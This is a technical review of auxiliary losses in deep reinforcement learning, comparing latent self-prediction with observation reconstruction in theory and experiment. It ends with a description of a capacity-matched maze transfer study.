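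Reusing data intensively can also degrade the features. In *R2R2*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 20 gradient updates per environment step instead of the usual one. They added a penalty on the average product of each pair of features, which discourages features from duplicating one another, and a second penalty on features that hardly vary. At that rate, the penalties raised the score of TD7, an agent with a self-prediction loss, by about 22%. Similar penalties in computer vision first subtract each feature's mean, but Song and colleagues skipped this step because it removes the constant vector, which is always an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue 1.

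A contrastive loss, such as the one Wang and colleagues included among their eight, prevents collapse more directly. It usually requires the network to pick out the true later observation from a batch of N candidates. If the features are constant, the network can't tell the candidates apart, and the loss stays at log N.

The main loss helps too. If all states have the same features, the value head gives them all the same values, and the value loss stays high wherever the true values differ. Ni and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. If the features predict their own successors and the value head is exactly right, the expected reward follows from quantities the network already has:

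r(s, a) = Q(φ(s), a) − γ·E[max Q(φ(s′), a′)], with the maximum over a′

An agent with a value loss and L_self doesn't need a separate head for predicting reward. The protection against collapse is weakest early in a task with rare rewards. Until the agent has seen a reward, constant features and zero values bring both losses to zero.

### What the losses keep from a maze image

In the maze used by Wang and colleagues, the agent sees an image of 15 by 15 cells with three colour values each, or 675 numbers. The walls don't move, so a decoder that always draws the empty maze is wrong only in the agent's cell and gets at least 672 numbers right without using the features. The average error is therefore small, although the features may contain almost no information about the agent's position, which the agent needs to know to find the exit.

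All the remaining error comes from the agent's position, so enough training with a large enough weight λ would eventually make the features encode position. But the signal is weak, because it comes from only three numbers out of 675 and the value loss also shapes the trunk.

Latent self-prediction does not reconstruct the walls. A feature that depends only on the walls is the same in every image, so it can be predicted immediately and adds nothing to the loss. As long as training keeps the features varied, they must vary with the agent's position, because nothing else in this maze changes.

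Reconstruction's drawback is mild in the maze because the background is fixed. The decoder can store the walls in its weights, so the features don't have to encode them. If the background moved, the features would have to encode it too, leaving less capacity to represent the agent.

### Eigenvectors, singular vectors and a flickering lamp

The simplified setting also shows which features self-prediction learns, at least when P is symmetric. Tang and colleagues prove that training never lowers a score that, for features that are eigenvectors of P, equals the sum of their squared eigenvalues. The score is highest for the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, so latent self-prediction amounts to compressing the transition matrix. Tang and colleagues don't prove that training always reaches the highest score.

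In the three-state row, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and squaring makes the last two equal. With two features, self-prediction can therefore settle on the constant plus either the left-right difference or the jumpy vector (1, −2, 1), because both pairs score 1 + 0.25. If the reward is in state 3, the true values are (2.54, 3.10, 4.36). The jumpy pair can fit them only as (3.45, 3.10, 3.45), so an agent using it can't tell the two ends of the row apart. Successor features don't have this tie, because they weight the left-right difference by 1.82 and the jumpy vector by 0.69.

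Predicting the next observation leads to different features. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (*When does Self-Prediction help?*, 2024) call this loss observation reconstruction, although its target is the next observation. If every state has its own one-hot code (a list of zeros with a single 1), the expected next observation is a row of P. The network then minimizes the loss by reproducing P as closely as d features allow. Voelcker and colleagues show that the features come to span the top d left singular vectors of P.

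In this setting, the target of plain input reconstruction is the identity matrix. Its singular values are all equal, so no set of d features reconstructs the input better than any other, and the loss gives the trunk no information about which states follow which.

When P is symmetric, its eigenvectors and singular vectors span the same spaces, and the two next-state losses learn the same features. Tang and colleagues built a small asymmetric example in which self-prediction fails. States 1 and 2 each lead to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 always leads to state 1. States 1 and 2 therefore have identical futures, and states 2 and 3 have identical pasts. Features for predicting the future should group states 1 and 2, but self-prediction also uses those features as targets, which favors grouping states 2 and 3. Over 100 random starts, self-prediction mostly stayed where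 it began. Next-observation prediction doesn't have this conflict. Two features, one marking states 1 and 2 and the other marking state 3, predict the next-state probabilities exactly.

To remedy this, they trained two sets of features, one that predicts forwards and one that predicts backwards. They tested a deep version on the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, a suite of 3D environments, against an agent that only predicted forwards, with three runs per task. The two agents did about equally well overall. Adding backward prediction raised scores by as much as 0.4 of the human score on some tasks and lowered them on others. The conflict occurs in a three-state example, but it doesn't seem to be the main bottleneck for large agents.

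According to the theory so far, next-observation prediction should work better than latent self-prediction. Earlier work that Voelcker and colleagues cite shows that the top singular vectors are the best linear features when nothing is known about the reward. But researchers had found that latent self-prediction worked better on many benchmarks. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this mismatch between theory and results to the value loss, which earlier analyses left out.

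If we add a distraction to the three-state row, a lamp that switches on or off with probability 0.1 at each step whatever the agent does, there are six combinations of position and lamp. The lamp alone has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and the eigenvalues of the combined process are all the products of these with 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The two largest are 1 and 0.8, which belong to the constant and the lamp. A two-feature trunk that follows the theory for either loss, trained alone, therefore records the lamp and drops the agent's position.

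Now add the value loss. Let state 3 give a reward of 1 and state 1 a reward of −1, so that the values are (−1.82, 0, 1.82) whether the lamp is on or off. Features for the constant and the left-right position fit these values exactly. The two auxiliary losses treat this pair very differently:

| Two features | Next-observation error | Self-prediction error | Can fit the values? |
|---|---|---|---|
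| Constant and lamp | 0.82 | 0 | No |
| Constant and position | 1.21 | 0 | Yes |

The errors are sums of squares over the six states, measured against the expected next observation or the expected next features. Self-prediction error is zero for both pairs because the expected next value of an eigenvector is a multiple of its current value. Adding the value loss can therefore lead the trunk to represent position without increasing the self-prediction error. Next-observation error rises by 0.39 if the trunk stops representing the lamp, so next-observation prediction and the value loss favour different features. Voelcker and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the reward depends on few enough eigenvectors, the joint loss with self-prediction has a solution with no value error. With next-observation prediction, if those eigenvectors lie outside the top singular vectors, no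 solution of the joint loss minimises the value error.

Self-prediction allows features to omit information, as long as the remaining features can be predicted from their own earlier values. This property allows collapse, and it makes self-prediction a weak objective on its own because nothing determines which information to keep. It also makes self-prediction work well with the value loss, because the value loss can determine what to keep.

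The theory assumes a fixed policy and linear networks. The proof for self-prediction shows that a good joint solution exists, but not that training finds it. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the fixed-policy analyses omit the action, which practical predictors take as input.

### Tests on small games and simulated robots

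Voelcker and colleagues tested their predictions with DQN agents on MinAtar, five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per condition. Both losses did at least as well as plain DQN when added to the value loss, and self-prediction was the better of the two in three games. When the researchers blocked the value gradient, so that only the auxiliary loss trained the trunk, next-observation prediction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn useful features in several games.

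This is the pattern the theory predicts. Seaquest, the game with the rarest rewards, was an exception. There, next-observation prediction without the value gradient did much better than with it, and matched self-prediction with the value gradient. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that when reward is this rare, features based only on observed transitions may work better.

Two other predictions held up less well. In theory, scrambling the observation with any invertible matrix should leave self-prediction's solutions intact but harm next-observation prediction, whose singular vectors change with the matrix. In practice, multiplying the pixels by a random binary matrix made every agent much worse, and self-prediction recovered more of its performance than the others in only two games. This may be partly because the convolutional layer relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

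To test distractions, they added channels to the image. When these contained random on-off noise, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. When they showed two copies of Freeway, another of the games, played at random, no loss had a clear advantage, and several agents learned nothing. The Freeway test is the closest to the lamp example, so the theory's explanation remains unconfirmed for the kind of distraction that matters most. On 15 simulated control tasks, self-prediction generally did better than in the games.

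Ni and colleagues found a clearer difference with another kind of distraction. They added between 16 and 256 random numbers, redrawn at every step, to the observations of MuJoCo robots and ran each condition 12 times. Agents that predicted the next observation degraded much faster than agents that predicted their own features. A plain agent with no auxiliary loss did worse than either, even though it never had to predict the noise. With 128 extra numbers, all the agents failed badly on the four-legged Ant.

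The linear theory doesn't explain this result. Noise that is independent from step to step adds no large eigenvalues or singular values, so it shouldn't displace useful features. A more likely cause is that the decoder's large, unpredictable errors make the gradient noisier.

Without the distractions, self-prediction greatly outperformed the plain agent on three of the four MuJoCo tasks. It also matched or beat a more complicated agent that learned a reward model and planned three steps ahead. Since Ni and colleagues kept the same reinforcement-learning method and changed only the auxiliary loss, the gain over the plain agent is good evidence that the loss helps on the training task.

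### When the agent sees only part of the environment

Reconstruction has an advantage when the agent can't see everything at once. In MiniGrid, for instance, the agent sees a window of 7 by 7 cells and may need to remember a key that has left its view, so its features have to summarise a history of observations. Features that omit the key can still predict their own next values perfectly, because the next features will omit it too. A head that predicts observations would make an error as soon as the key came back into view.

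Ni and colleagues express this as a hierarchy. If features suffice to predict the reward and the next observation, and the agent can update them step by step, they also suffice to predict the features at the next step. Features that suffice to predict the reward and the next step's features also suffice to predict the optimal action values. Neither implication holds in reverse, so observation prediction retains the most information and the value loss alone retains the least.

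The researchers recommend self-prediction for noisy or distracting tasks and observation prediction for tasks with rare rewards. Their results on 20 MiniGrid tasks with rare rewards, with nine runs each, fit the second recommendation. Agents that predicted the next observation learned fastest, followed by those that used self-prediction and then those with no auxiliary loss. These tasks suit observation prediction because each observation is only 147 noise-free numbers and the environment is deterministic.

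In *Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation*, Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained features only to predict future observations, with no gradient from reward. In one of their tests, an agent in a grid had to find a hidden target using its own coordinates and an unreliable signal about whether it was getting closer. An agent without memory reached an average return of about 0.2. The agents with predictive features did as well as agents trained entirely from reward and, when trained from scratch, learned faster.

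Among saved versions of an agent, those that predicted the future more accurately also earned more reward. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both prediction and reward improve during training. Kwon and colleagues also found cases where the agent predicted accurately but still struggled, so learning a policy could be difficult even with good features.

Predicting observations takes little compute when they are short lists of physical measurements. Lange and colleagues compared auxiliary targets on five such tasks, from a pendulum with 3 numbers per observation to a humanoid with 292, using two standard actor-critic agents and five runs per condition. Predicting the next observation, or the change in observation, worked better than predicting the reward. The gains appeared only on the more complex tasks. On the hardest task, sliding a puck to a target with a robot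 arm, one of the agents learned nothing from raw observations but did learn with the auxiliary features.

Some of the improvement over raw observations may come from giving the agent a larger input, however. For a simulated cheetah, the auxiliary network turned 17 numbers into 257. The comparison between targets is fairer because they all used the same network.

### Joining the two losses

The losses fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. Liu and colleagues trained an agent to predict both its next features and the next observation, then removed one loss at a time on 28 visual control tasks. The full agent averaged 5.05 times the score of DrQ-v2, an earlier agent for the same tasks. The average fell to 4.29 times without next-observation prediction and to 2.62 times without next-feature prediction.

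These averages exaggerate the differences, because DrQ-v2 scores close to zero on the hardest tasks and a small gain there raises the average a lot. In raw points out of 1,000, the three versions scored 626, 615 and 608. The average over the middle half of the tasks was 1.61 for the full agent and 1.63 without observation prediction. Self-prediction was therefore important in this agent, while observation prediction helped mainly on a few hard tasks.

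To see what the features contained, Liu and colleagues also froze the trained networks and fitted linear predictors from their features to the robot's physical state, such as its joint positions, which the agent never received directly. Self-prediction features tended to be better for predicting the current state, while observation-prediction features were generally better for predicting the next state, after an action. The full agent came close to self-prediction on the current state and often fell between the two on the next.

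The decoder's benefit probably appeared there because it takes features of the state and action together, even though reconstructing pixels seems to require a precise account of the present. The combination was less successful on Atari games with little training data, where its mean score was 0.81 of the human level, compared with 0.93 for an agent that predicted only observations and 0.90 for one that predicted only features.

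### Policy features and value features

The policy head and the value head of an actor-critic agent may not need the same information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The policy needs only two feature values, one for each decision. If it keeps only these, its current features reveal nothing about the next ones, because good and bad parts arrive in random order. The value head needs much more information, because the expected return depends on how many parts are left.

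They tested the idea by giving the policy and the value function separate trunks. Their measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table gives the change relative to a shared trunk for a standard actor-critic agent, PPO, on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels:

| Information that the features contain about | Policy features | Value features |
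|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The separate policy trunk almost stopped encoding the next state, whereas the value trunk encoded far more of it. Next-state prediction therefore suits value features but conflicts with what policy features learn on their own. Garcin and colleagues found that auxiliary losses that conflicted with the policy's specialisation tended to perform poorly. They also prove an upper bound on the gap between an agent's returns on training levels and on new ones. The bound grows with the amount of information the policy features contain about the level, so a policy that keeps less of this information can generalise better.

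Improving the value features can also harm the policy, because value estimates influence which actions the policy learns and so which data the agent collects. Some auxiliary losses made value predictions more accurate but could stop the agent from reaching the best policy. These findings come from agents that learn only from their latest experience, and may not carry over to DQN, where the action values themselves determine the policy.

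### Aiming the auxiliary head at what decides success

One option is to specify directly which information the features should keep. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) does this for a robot that plans with a latent world model, a network that predicts how actions change its features. The planner picks the actions whose predicted final features are closest to those of a goal image. Success, however, depends on physical quantities, such as whether the robot's hand is within 2 cm of its goal position. In a cube-stacking task, a linear readout of the hand's position from the features had a typical error of 3.2 cm, so the features were too coarse to tell success from failure.

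They added a linear head that predicts the quantities in the success criterion, and discarded it after training. They applied the same head to the features of the real image and to the predicted features, because the planner compares the two. The readout error fell to 0.14 cm, but planning improved by much less. Over 2,000 trials per task, success rates rose from 30.1% to about 35% in stacking and from 91.5% to 95% in pushing a T-shaped block.

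The effect depended on which quantities were predicted, in ways that are hard to anticipate. In stacking, predicting only the hand's position or only the object's made no significant difference, while predicting both helped. In inserting a coffee pod, predicting only the object's position helped, but predicting both did not. With a different, frozen image encoder, predicting only the object's position lowered the success rate in stacking by 7.7 percentage points. Hara and Suzuki mostly trained one model per condition, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of this variation.

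That frozen-encoder system also received the hand's position as an input, but its features didn't retain the position accurately enough. The success rate rose only when the system had to predict the position, much as Mirowski and colleagues' agent benefited more from predicting depth than from receiving it as an input. Predicting a quantity outside the success criterion, such as the hand's position in a task that judged only the block, had no significant effect. The method requires knowing the criterion during training, so it can't be used to choose which features to keep for a later task whose criterion is unknown.

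## The case that auxiliary losses mainly help training

An agent that scores higher with an auxiliary loss may have learned features that hold more reusable information, or it may just have trained better. On the sceptical view, the value loss can usually build adequate features by itself, so an auxiliary loss matters only when something hinders training, such as rare rewards, noisy value targets or a network that is losing its ability to learn. If this is right, an auxiliary loss should add little for an agent that already learns well, and other remedies for the same training problem should work about as well.

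### Three ways to help training

The simplest explanation is that auxiliary losses supply denser gradients. Before the agent in the maze first finds the exit, the value loss provides little training signal, and if the network's outputs start near zero, it barely changes the trunk. A decoder makes some error on every image, so every training sample supplies a gradient, as Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal point out. Noisy value targets cause a similar problem, because the useful part of their gradient emerges only after averaging over many samples. On this account, an auxiliary loss should help most where reward is rare or noisy, and denser rewards or more data should help in the same way.

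Another explanation is that auxiliary losses stop the rank of the features from falling. Suppose it falls to one, so that the features of every state are a multiple of the same vector v, or φ(s) = c(s)·v. A linear head with weights wₐ for action a then outputs

Q(s, a) = c(s)·(v·wₐ)

The term in brackets doesn't depend on the state, so whatever weights the head learns, it orders the actions the same way in every state where c(s) is positive and the opposite way where c(s) is negative. An auxiliary head with many varied outputs needs more directions than this, and its gradient keeps them in use, which is how Lyle and Rowland's random cumulants prevent collapse. If this explanation is right, the rank of the representation should fall in agents that fail and stay high in agents with the extra loss. Even a target unrelated to the task should help, as long as it differs between states.

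The third possibility is that auxiliary losses make agents less sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training. Suppose a run scores 100 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. If four runs in ten succeed, the average is 46. If an auxiliary loss raises that to eight in ten, the average is 82, although the best runs are no better. If this explanation is right, the gain should be largest at poorly chosen settings and shrink as the experimenter tunes the agent without the auxiliary loss.

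These mechanisms overlap, since a denser gradient may also preserve rank and stop runs from failing.

### When the value loss is enough

James Allchin tested the sceptical view directly in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (July 2026). In most of his tasks, an episode is a string of 4 to 32 binary digits. At each step, there is a 0.5 probability that the agent chooses the next digit; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if the digits form a number divisible by k, and nothing otherwise. To play well, it has to keep track of the remainder when the number so far is divided by k, which it never sees.

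Allchin measured success relative to the best possible rate for each task, so a score of 1 means optimal play. He also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the remainder from the agent's features. The "probe gap" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common remainder. The same kind of network learned the remainder perfectly when he trained it on the correct answers, so any shortfall came from learning rather than the network's capacity.

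He then added an auxiliary loss that trained the network to predict the true remainder. No real agent could use this loss, because it requires the answer, but it gives a rough upper limit on how much a better target could help. The base learner was PPO, with five runs per condition:

| k | PPO's score without the loss | Change in score from the loss | PPO's probe gap as a share of the gap with the loss |
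|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.31 |

For k = 2 and k = 3, PPO already scored close to the maximum, so the loss could hardly raise the score. PPO's features also already held most of the information that the loss would have added (last column), so a ceiling effect isn't the only explanation. For larger k, PPO learned less of the remainder by itself and gained more from the loss. The individual figures are uncertain, with intervals of up to ±0.27 around PPO's scores, but the overall pattern is clear.

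Other changes could replace the auxiliary loss. With k = 3, A2C, an older and weaker actor-critic method, scored 0.51, barely above the 0.48 of random play, and its probe gap was 0.02. Switching to PPO raised the score to 0.96 and the probe gap to 0.34. Training A2C for five times as long raised them to 0.95 and 0.34. Allchin also added a reward at every step, based on how much that step had changed the best achievable chance of success, which gave a gap of 0.35. Predicting the true remainder gave a gap of 0.36. All four changes therefore produced features with about the same amount of information about the remainder.

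More training didn't always work. In the parity task, the agent succeeds if the string contains an even number of 1s. Even with five times the training, A2C did no better than random play, and its probe gap stayed at 0.02. Allchin's analysis suggests why. If the environment picks any later digit at random, an even and an odd count become equally likely, whatever the agent did before. For an agent that hasn't yet learned to react to later digits, an early choice affects the reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, that happens with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The reward therefore carries almost no information about early choices, whereas a prediction loss can supply a useful gradient at every step. The extra reward, which also arrives at every step, raised the probe gap to 0.30, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the true state.

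A dense gradient isn't sufficient, however. In Allchin's study, the auxiliary loss helped only when its target contained information about the state. The earlier example, in which an extra input occasionally revealed the hidden state, comes from a separate set of runs with k = 5, where PPO alone scored 0.50 with a probe gap of 0.17. When the extra input was pure noise, adding a loss that predicted it made no real difference (a score of 0.50 and a probe gap of 0.14). When the input revealed the true state on one step in ten, the input alone accounted for most of the gain in score, and in matched runs the loss raised the probe gap from 0.38 to 0.47.

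*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) provides some theory for why the value loss can be enough. It compares two versions of the same training step on a value network with one hidden layer. One updates the trunk and head together, and the other updates only the head. Both start from the same parameters and use the same data and bootstrapped targets, so any difference comes from training the trunk. With enough data and hidden units, the full update has strictly lower prediction error and picks up the useful part of the target 2(d+1) times as strongly, where d is the number of dimensions in the observation. For ten dimensions, that is 22 times as strongly.

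The targets don't have to be accurate for this to work. In one version of the environment, only the last stage of an episode gives a reward. The last stage learns first, and its rough estimates then serve as targets for the stage before it. The signal travels back one stage per update while the later stages continue to improve.

The assumptions are narrow. The environments are artificial, with rewards and transitions that depend on quadratic functions of the observation, and the agent explores by acting at random. Each stage of the episode has its own network, with no shared trunk. The comparison covers a single early update and requires at least 64(d+1)² hidden units, or 7,744 for ten dimensions. Most importantly, the target must already contain some of the quadratic signal, which it doesn't when every reward and every estimate is zero. The analysis supports the claim that the value loss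 can build useful features, but because it includes no auxiliary loss, it doesn't show whether one would build better features.

### Rare rewards and limited data

If density is what matters, auxiliary losses should help most when reward is rare but the agent can still find it. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern on 60 grid-world tasks. The agent saw only a small window of the grid, had to work out the goal, and received a single reward at the end of an episode if it succeeded. The auxiliary head predicted a short text that described the agent's position, goal, current subgoal and inventory, and whether its last action had helped. The simulator supplied most of this text. They compared this agent with the same PPO agent without the auxiliary head, with ten runs each.

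The tasks came in four levels of difficulty, with 15 tasks in each. Both agents did well on the easy tasks, and the loss made no difference. The agent with the loss did better on all the medium tasks, which required making the goal object before reaching or holding it, and on about 40% of the hard tasks. Both agents failed on the hardest tasks. A denser gradient can train the trunk before any reward arrives, but it doesn't provide information about which actions lead to reward.

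The content of the text mattered too. On one medium task, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal reached an average return of about 0.1, while agents that predicted only their position and last action did well. Both versions supplied a gradient at every step, so gradient density can't explain the difference. The text also contained information the agent couldn't see directly, so this test favors auxiliary losses more than reconstructing the input or predicting the next state would.

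Nasir and colleagues also tracked the rank of the trunk's features throughout training and found that it collapsed under plain PPO but not with the auxiliary loss. But they note that rank also rises when an agent learns to complete the task. The agents trained with the loss succeeded more often, so their higher rank could be a result of success rather than its cause. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to preserve the rank by some other means and check whether the score still improved.

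Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal's VizDoom experiments bear on the third explanation, sensitivity to settings. Their A2C agent normally learned from sequences of 128 steps, but it failed to learn when they shortened the sequences to eight. Adding the image-prediction loss restored its performance on all three scenarios and in some cases raised it above the original level. Shorter sequences also make the batch smaller, so they tried eight-step sequences with 16 times as many parallel copies of the agent, which restored the batch size. This agent still didn't recover, so batch size alone can't explain the failure.

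The average scores combined runs in which the agent kept improving with runs in which it stopped improving early and rarely recovered. With 32-step sequences and no auxiliary loss, six out of ten runs stalled in this way. Much of an average gain in such an experiment may therefore come from fewer failed runs. The loss generally helped even without careful tuning of its weight λ, whose best value ranged from 10 to 500 across the scenarios and prediction lengths tested.

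More data can reduce the need for an auxiliary loss. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* describes REPPO, an agent that learns only from its latest experience. Removing REPPO's self-prediction loss had little effect on the average score when each round of training used 131,072 transitions, but lowered it more clearly with 32,768. Two other components, a limit on how far each update can change the policy and a classification-style value loss, were important with either amount of data.

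*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* also conjectures why the loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The loss may help the network retain information when the reward is uninformative, but only interfere when the reward is a good enough guide. The paper didn't test this conjecture, but it fits the results from Allchin's counters, where the loss made no difference on easy tasks and a large difference on hard ones.

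### Augmentation, normalisation and better networks

A stricter test of the sceptical view is to give the plain agent a different improvement and see whether it catches up. For agents that learn from images, this is usually data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped or shifted copies of each image. It needs no extra head or target. The value loss trains the network to give similar estimates for slightly different versions of the same scene, which discourages the trunk from relying on exact pixel positions.

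In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) compared augmentation with many self-supervised losses, which take their targets from the agent's own data. These included contrastive losses, reconstruction, and prediction of the next state, action or reward. On six simulated control tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps each, 11 of 19 approaches with such a loss failed to beat a baseline that used only augmentation. Some did worse than an agent with no augmentation. None beat DrQ or RAD, two agents with carefully designed augmentation and no auxiliary loss.

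They then searched automatically for the best weighted mixture of losses. The best mixture did slightly better than RAD but worse than DrQ. On a real robot arm that had to reach a target, augmentation alone beat both a contrastive loss and a mixture from the search, while an agent without augmentation failed to learn.

On seven Atari games, however, augmentation lowered the scores, and input reconstruction was the only loss that clearly improved on the plain agent. Augmentation is therefore not a general replacement for auxiliary losses. The experiments used one learning rate for all the control tasks and stopped early in training, so some losses might have done better with more tuning or longer training. The results still show that an auxiliary loss's gain on a control task means little unless it also beats a well-augmented agent.

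When the input is a list of physical measurements instead of an image, rescaling it can provide much of the benefit. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) began with an earlier agent that learned its features by predicting the next observation. Its prediction loss was at most 0.16 on four simple simulated robots, but 139 on a humanoid and 272 on a running dog. A few measurements with large ranges produced most of the error, so the features represented the rest poorly. The agent scored 66 on the dog, while MR.Q, a strong agent that predicts its own next features, scored 300.

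The researchers rescaled each measurement by its recent average and spread. This made next-observation prediction work much better, but it also helped agents that predicted nothing. With rescaling and no auxiliary losses, their agent trailed MR.Q only slightly on tasks with this kind of input. The two agents differ in other ways, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate of what self-prediction adds. Still, the small gap suggests that comparisons with unnormalised agents overstate the benefit.

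A change to the value network can also improve performance more than an auxiliary loss does. *ChronoSRL* (2026) added losses that shape the geometry of the features to an existing self-supervised agent, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. On the hardest maze, these losses raised the agent's score over the whole of training from 143 to 335. Replacing the main value network with a redesigned one, without the extra losses, raised it to 647. On a humanoid task, three of four runs with the added losses failed to learn, which the paper attributes to a conflict with the original agent's feature normalisation.

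The results in *Beyond Isolation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) are harder for the sceptic to explain. The paper combined three kinds of improvement on 18 continuous-control tasks, with eight runs each. One was a set of losses that trained an encoder to predict rewards, next features and the end of an episode. Another was SimBa, a network design intended to keep optimisation stable and prevent plasticity loss, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn from new data. The auxiliary losses lowered the plain network's performance, mainly on walking and running tasks, but they helped SimBa, and the combination outperformed either improvement alone. If auxiliary losses only made up for poor training, they should have helped the plain network most.

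One possible explanation is that the encoder's features left out information the agent needed, because the encoder learned only from the prediction losses, not the value loss. The researchers tested a related idea by passing the original state and action to the value and policy networks along with the learned features. On SimBa, this raised performance by a further 25% in locomotion and 12% in manipulation. Without SimBa, it didn't help. On a subset of six tasks, it lowered the plain agent's score from 0.175 to 0.160 but raised the full system's from 0.514 to 0.657. The full system also changed how the agent sampled its stored experience. Stable training and predictive features seem to have complemented each other here, so one can't simply replace the other.

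### Better training and better features can occur together

The two explanations are compatible, since a loss that keeps the features varied early in training may also leave them with more information at the end. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld found that predictive losses made learning better and more stable, particularly in small networks. They also found that predicting further ahead produced features that transferred better in some settings. The first result supports the sceptical view, because a larger network might provide the same benefit, but the second is a benefit to the features themselves.

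An agent's score on the training task doesn't show whether an auxiliary loss improved its features, because the same score is compatible with very different features. Allchin found nine tasks in which the agent fell well short of optimal play. Its probe gaps on these tasks ranged from 0.03, which means the probe could hardly read the state from the features, to 0.65. In one task, the agent had to end the string with 1000. The probe gap was 0.62, but the agent scored only 0.41, so its features contained the information but it failed to act on it. An auxiliary loss that improved these features further might not have raised the score.

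An auxiliary loss can also seem almost useless from the training scores alone but help much more on longer inputs. In the matched runs with k = 5, the loss raised the score by only 0.03 on strings of the lengths used in training, but from 0.61 to 0.80 on strings of 65 to 128 digits, several times longer than any in training. The result on longer strings varied considerably between runs, and a longer string is still the same task.

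Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal distinguish between finding the same features sooner and finding different ones, which suggests a way to test the sceptical view. An experimenter could train two agents with networks of the same size and architecture, one with the auxiliary loss and one without it, letting the second train longer until it reaches the same score, and then compare how well their frozen features transfer. If the loss only speeds up training, both sets of features should transfer equally well. If the features trained with the loss still transfer better, faster training can't be the whole explanation.

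## How a capacity-matched comparison isolates the loss

Comparing the frozen features of two agents reveals the effect of an auxiliary loss only if nothing else differs between the agents. New methods usually change more than the loss. They may also use a wider trunk, extra inputs or a new way of reusing stored data, and then the gain over an older agent cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

Suppose an old agent scores 50, and a new one with a wider trunk and an auxiliary loss scores 70. To find the source of the 20-point gain, we need two more agents, one with only the wider trunk and one with only the loss. If the first scores 68 and the second 52, the trunk accounts for most of the gain. If the scores are reversed, the loss does. If both score 50, the gain depends on the combination. Zhao and colleagues found something close to this last case, with auxiliary losses that hurt a plain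 network but helped a better-designed one.

Changing only the auxiliary loss avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues study auxiliary losses partly because adding or swapping one doesn't change the representation's size or functional capacity. Since the experimenter discards the auxiliary head after training, the loss can only affect which function training finds among those the network can represent. Machado also separates changes to the network from changes to the objective in the university course *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, and presents the maze study, which Machado co-wrote, as an "apples-to-apples comparison".

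### One maze, 173 tasks

The agent in the maze study moves one cell up, down, left or right, and stays in place if it walks into a wall. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each episode starts in a random cell. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 100 steps, the experiment moves it to a new random cell and discards that transition, so the network never learns from the artificial jump.

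The image shows the agent and the walls but not the goal. The same image therefore has a different value in each task, and the agent can locate the goal only from reward. Any of the maze's 173 open cells can be the goal. Moving the goal changes the reward and the cell where the episode ends, but the maze's other dynamics stay the same. This is close to the kind of change that successor features handle, although the best policy also changes with the goal.

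Wang and colleagues ranked the 173 tasks by their similarity to the training task. For each goal, they found the best policy with a table of values and computed the successor representation under that policy, which gives 173 × 173 = 29,929 numbers per task. The similarity of two tasks is the dot product of their lists of numbers, which is high when the best routes in both tasks pass through the same cells. This measure accounts for walls, whereas straight-line distance would treat two cells on either side of a wall as close.

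Miahi's 2022 thesis, *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is based on an earlier version of the study and includes a map of the ranking. The training goal is in the tenth of 15 rows, and the top two rows contain the 30 least similar goals. The ranking depends on more than shared routes, because the dot product also grows with the number of visits. The researchers chose the dot product so that magnitude would count as well as direction.

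### Training, freezing and retraining

A DQN agent first learned to reach the training goal, choosing a random action 10% of the time. It trained on the joint loss, which included one auxiliary loss or none. The researchers saved the trunk as soon as the agent had reached the goal in 100 consecutive episodes, to guard against overfitting to the training task.

They then copied the frozen trunk into a new agent without the auxiliary head. The new agent had a freshly initialized value head with two hidden layers of 64 units, and it trained with DQN for 100,000 steps to reach a new goal. The old value head would have started the agent with values for the wrong goal. Because the head was new, any advantage over learning from scratch must come from the trunk.

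Every 10,000 steps, the researchers recorded the average return over the last 100 episodes, and they summed these readings to get the score. Miahi gives the highest possible return as 1, so with ten readings in the transfer phase, the highest possible score there is about 10. A maximum return of 1 also suggests that the recorded return doesn't discount long routes. If so, the score measures how soon an agent learns to reach the goal reliably and doesn't penalize detours.

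The study has three baselines:

- The scratch agent starts from random parameters and trains the whole network on the new task.
- The random agent has a frozen trunk that never trained. If it did as well as the others, the gain would come from the network's structure, and training the trunk would have added nothing.
- The input agent has no trunk and passes the image directly to the value head. If it learned fastest, a smaller network would be enough for this maze.

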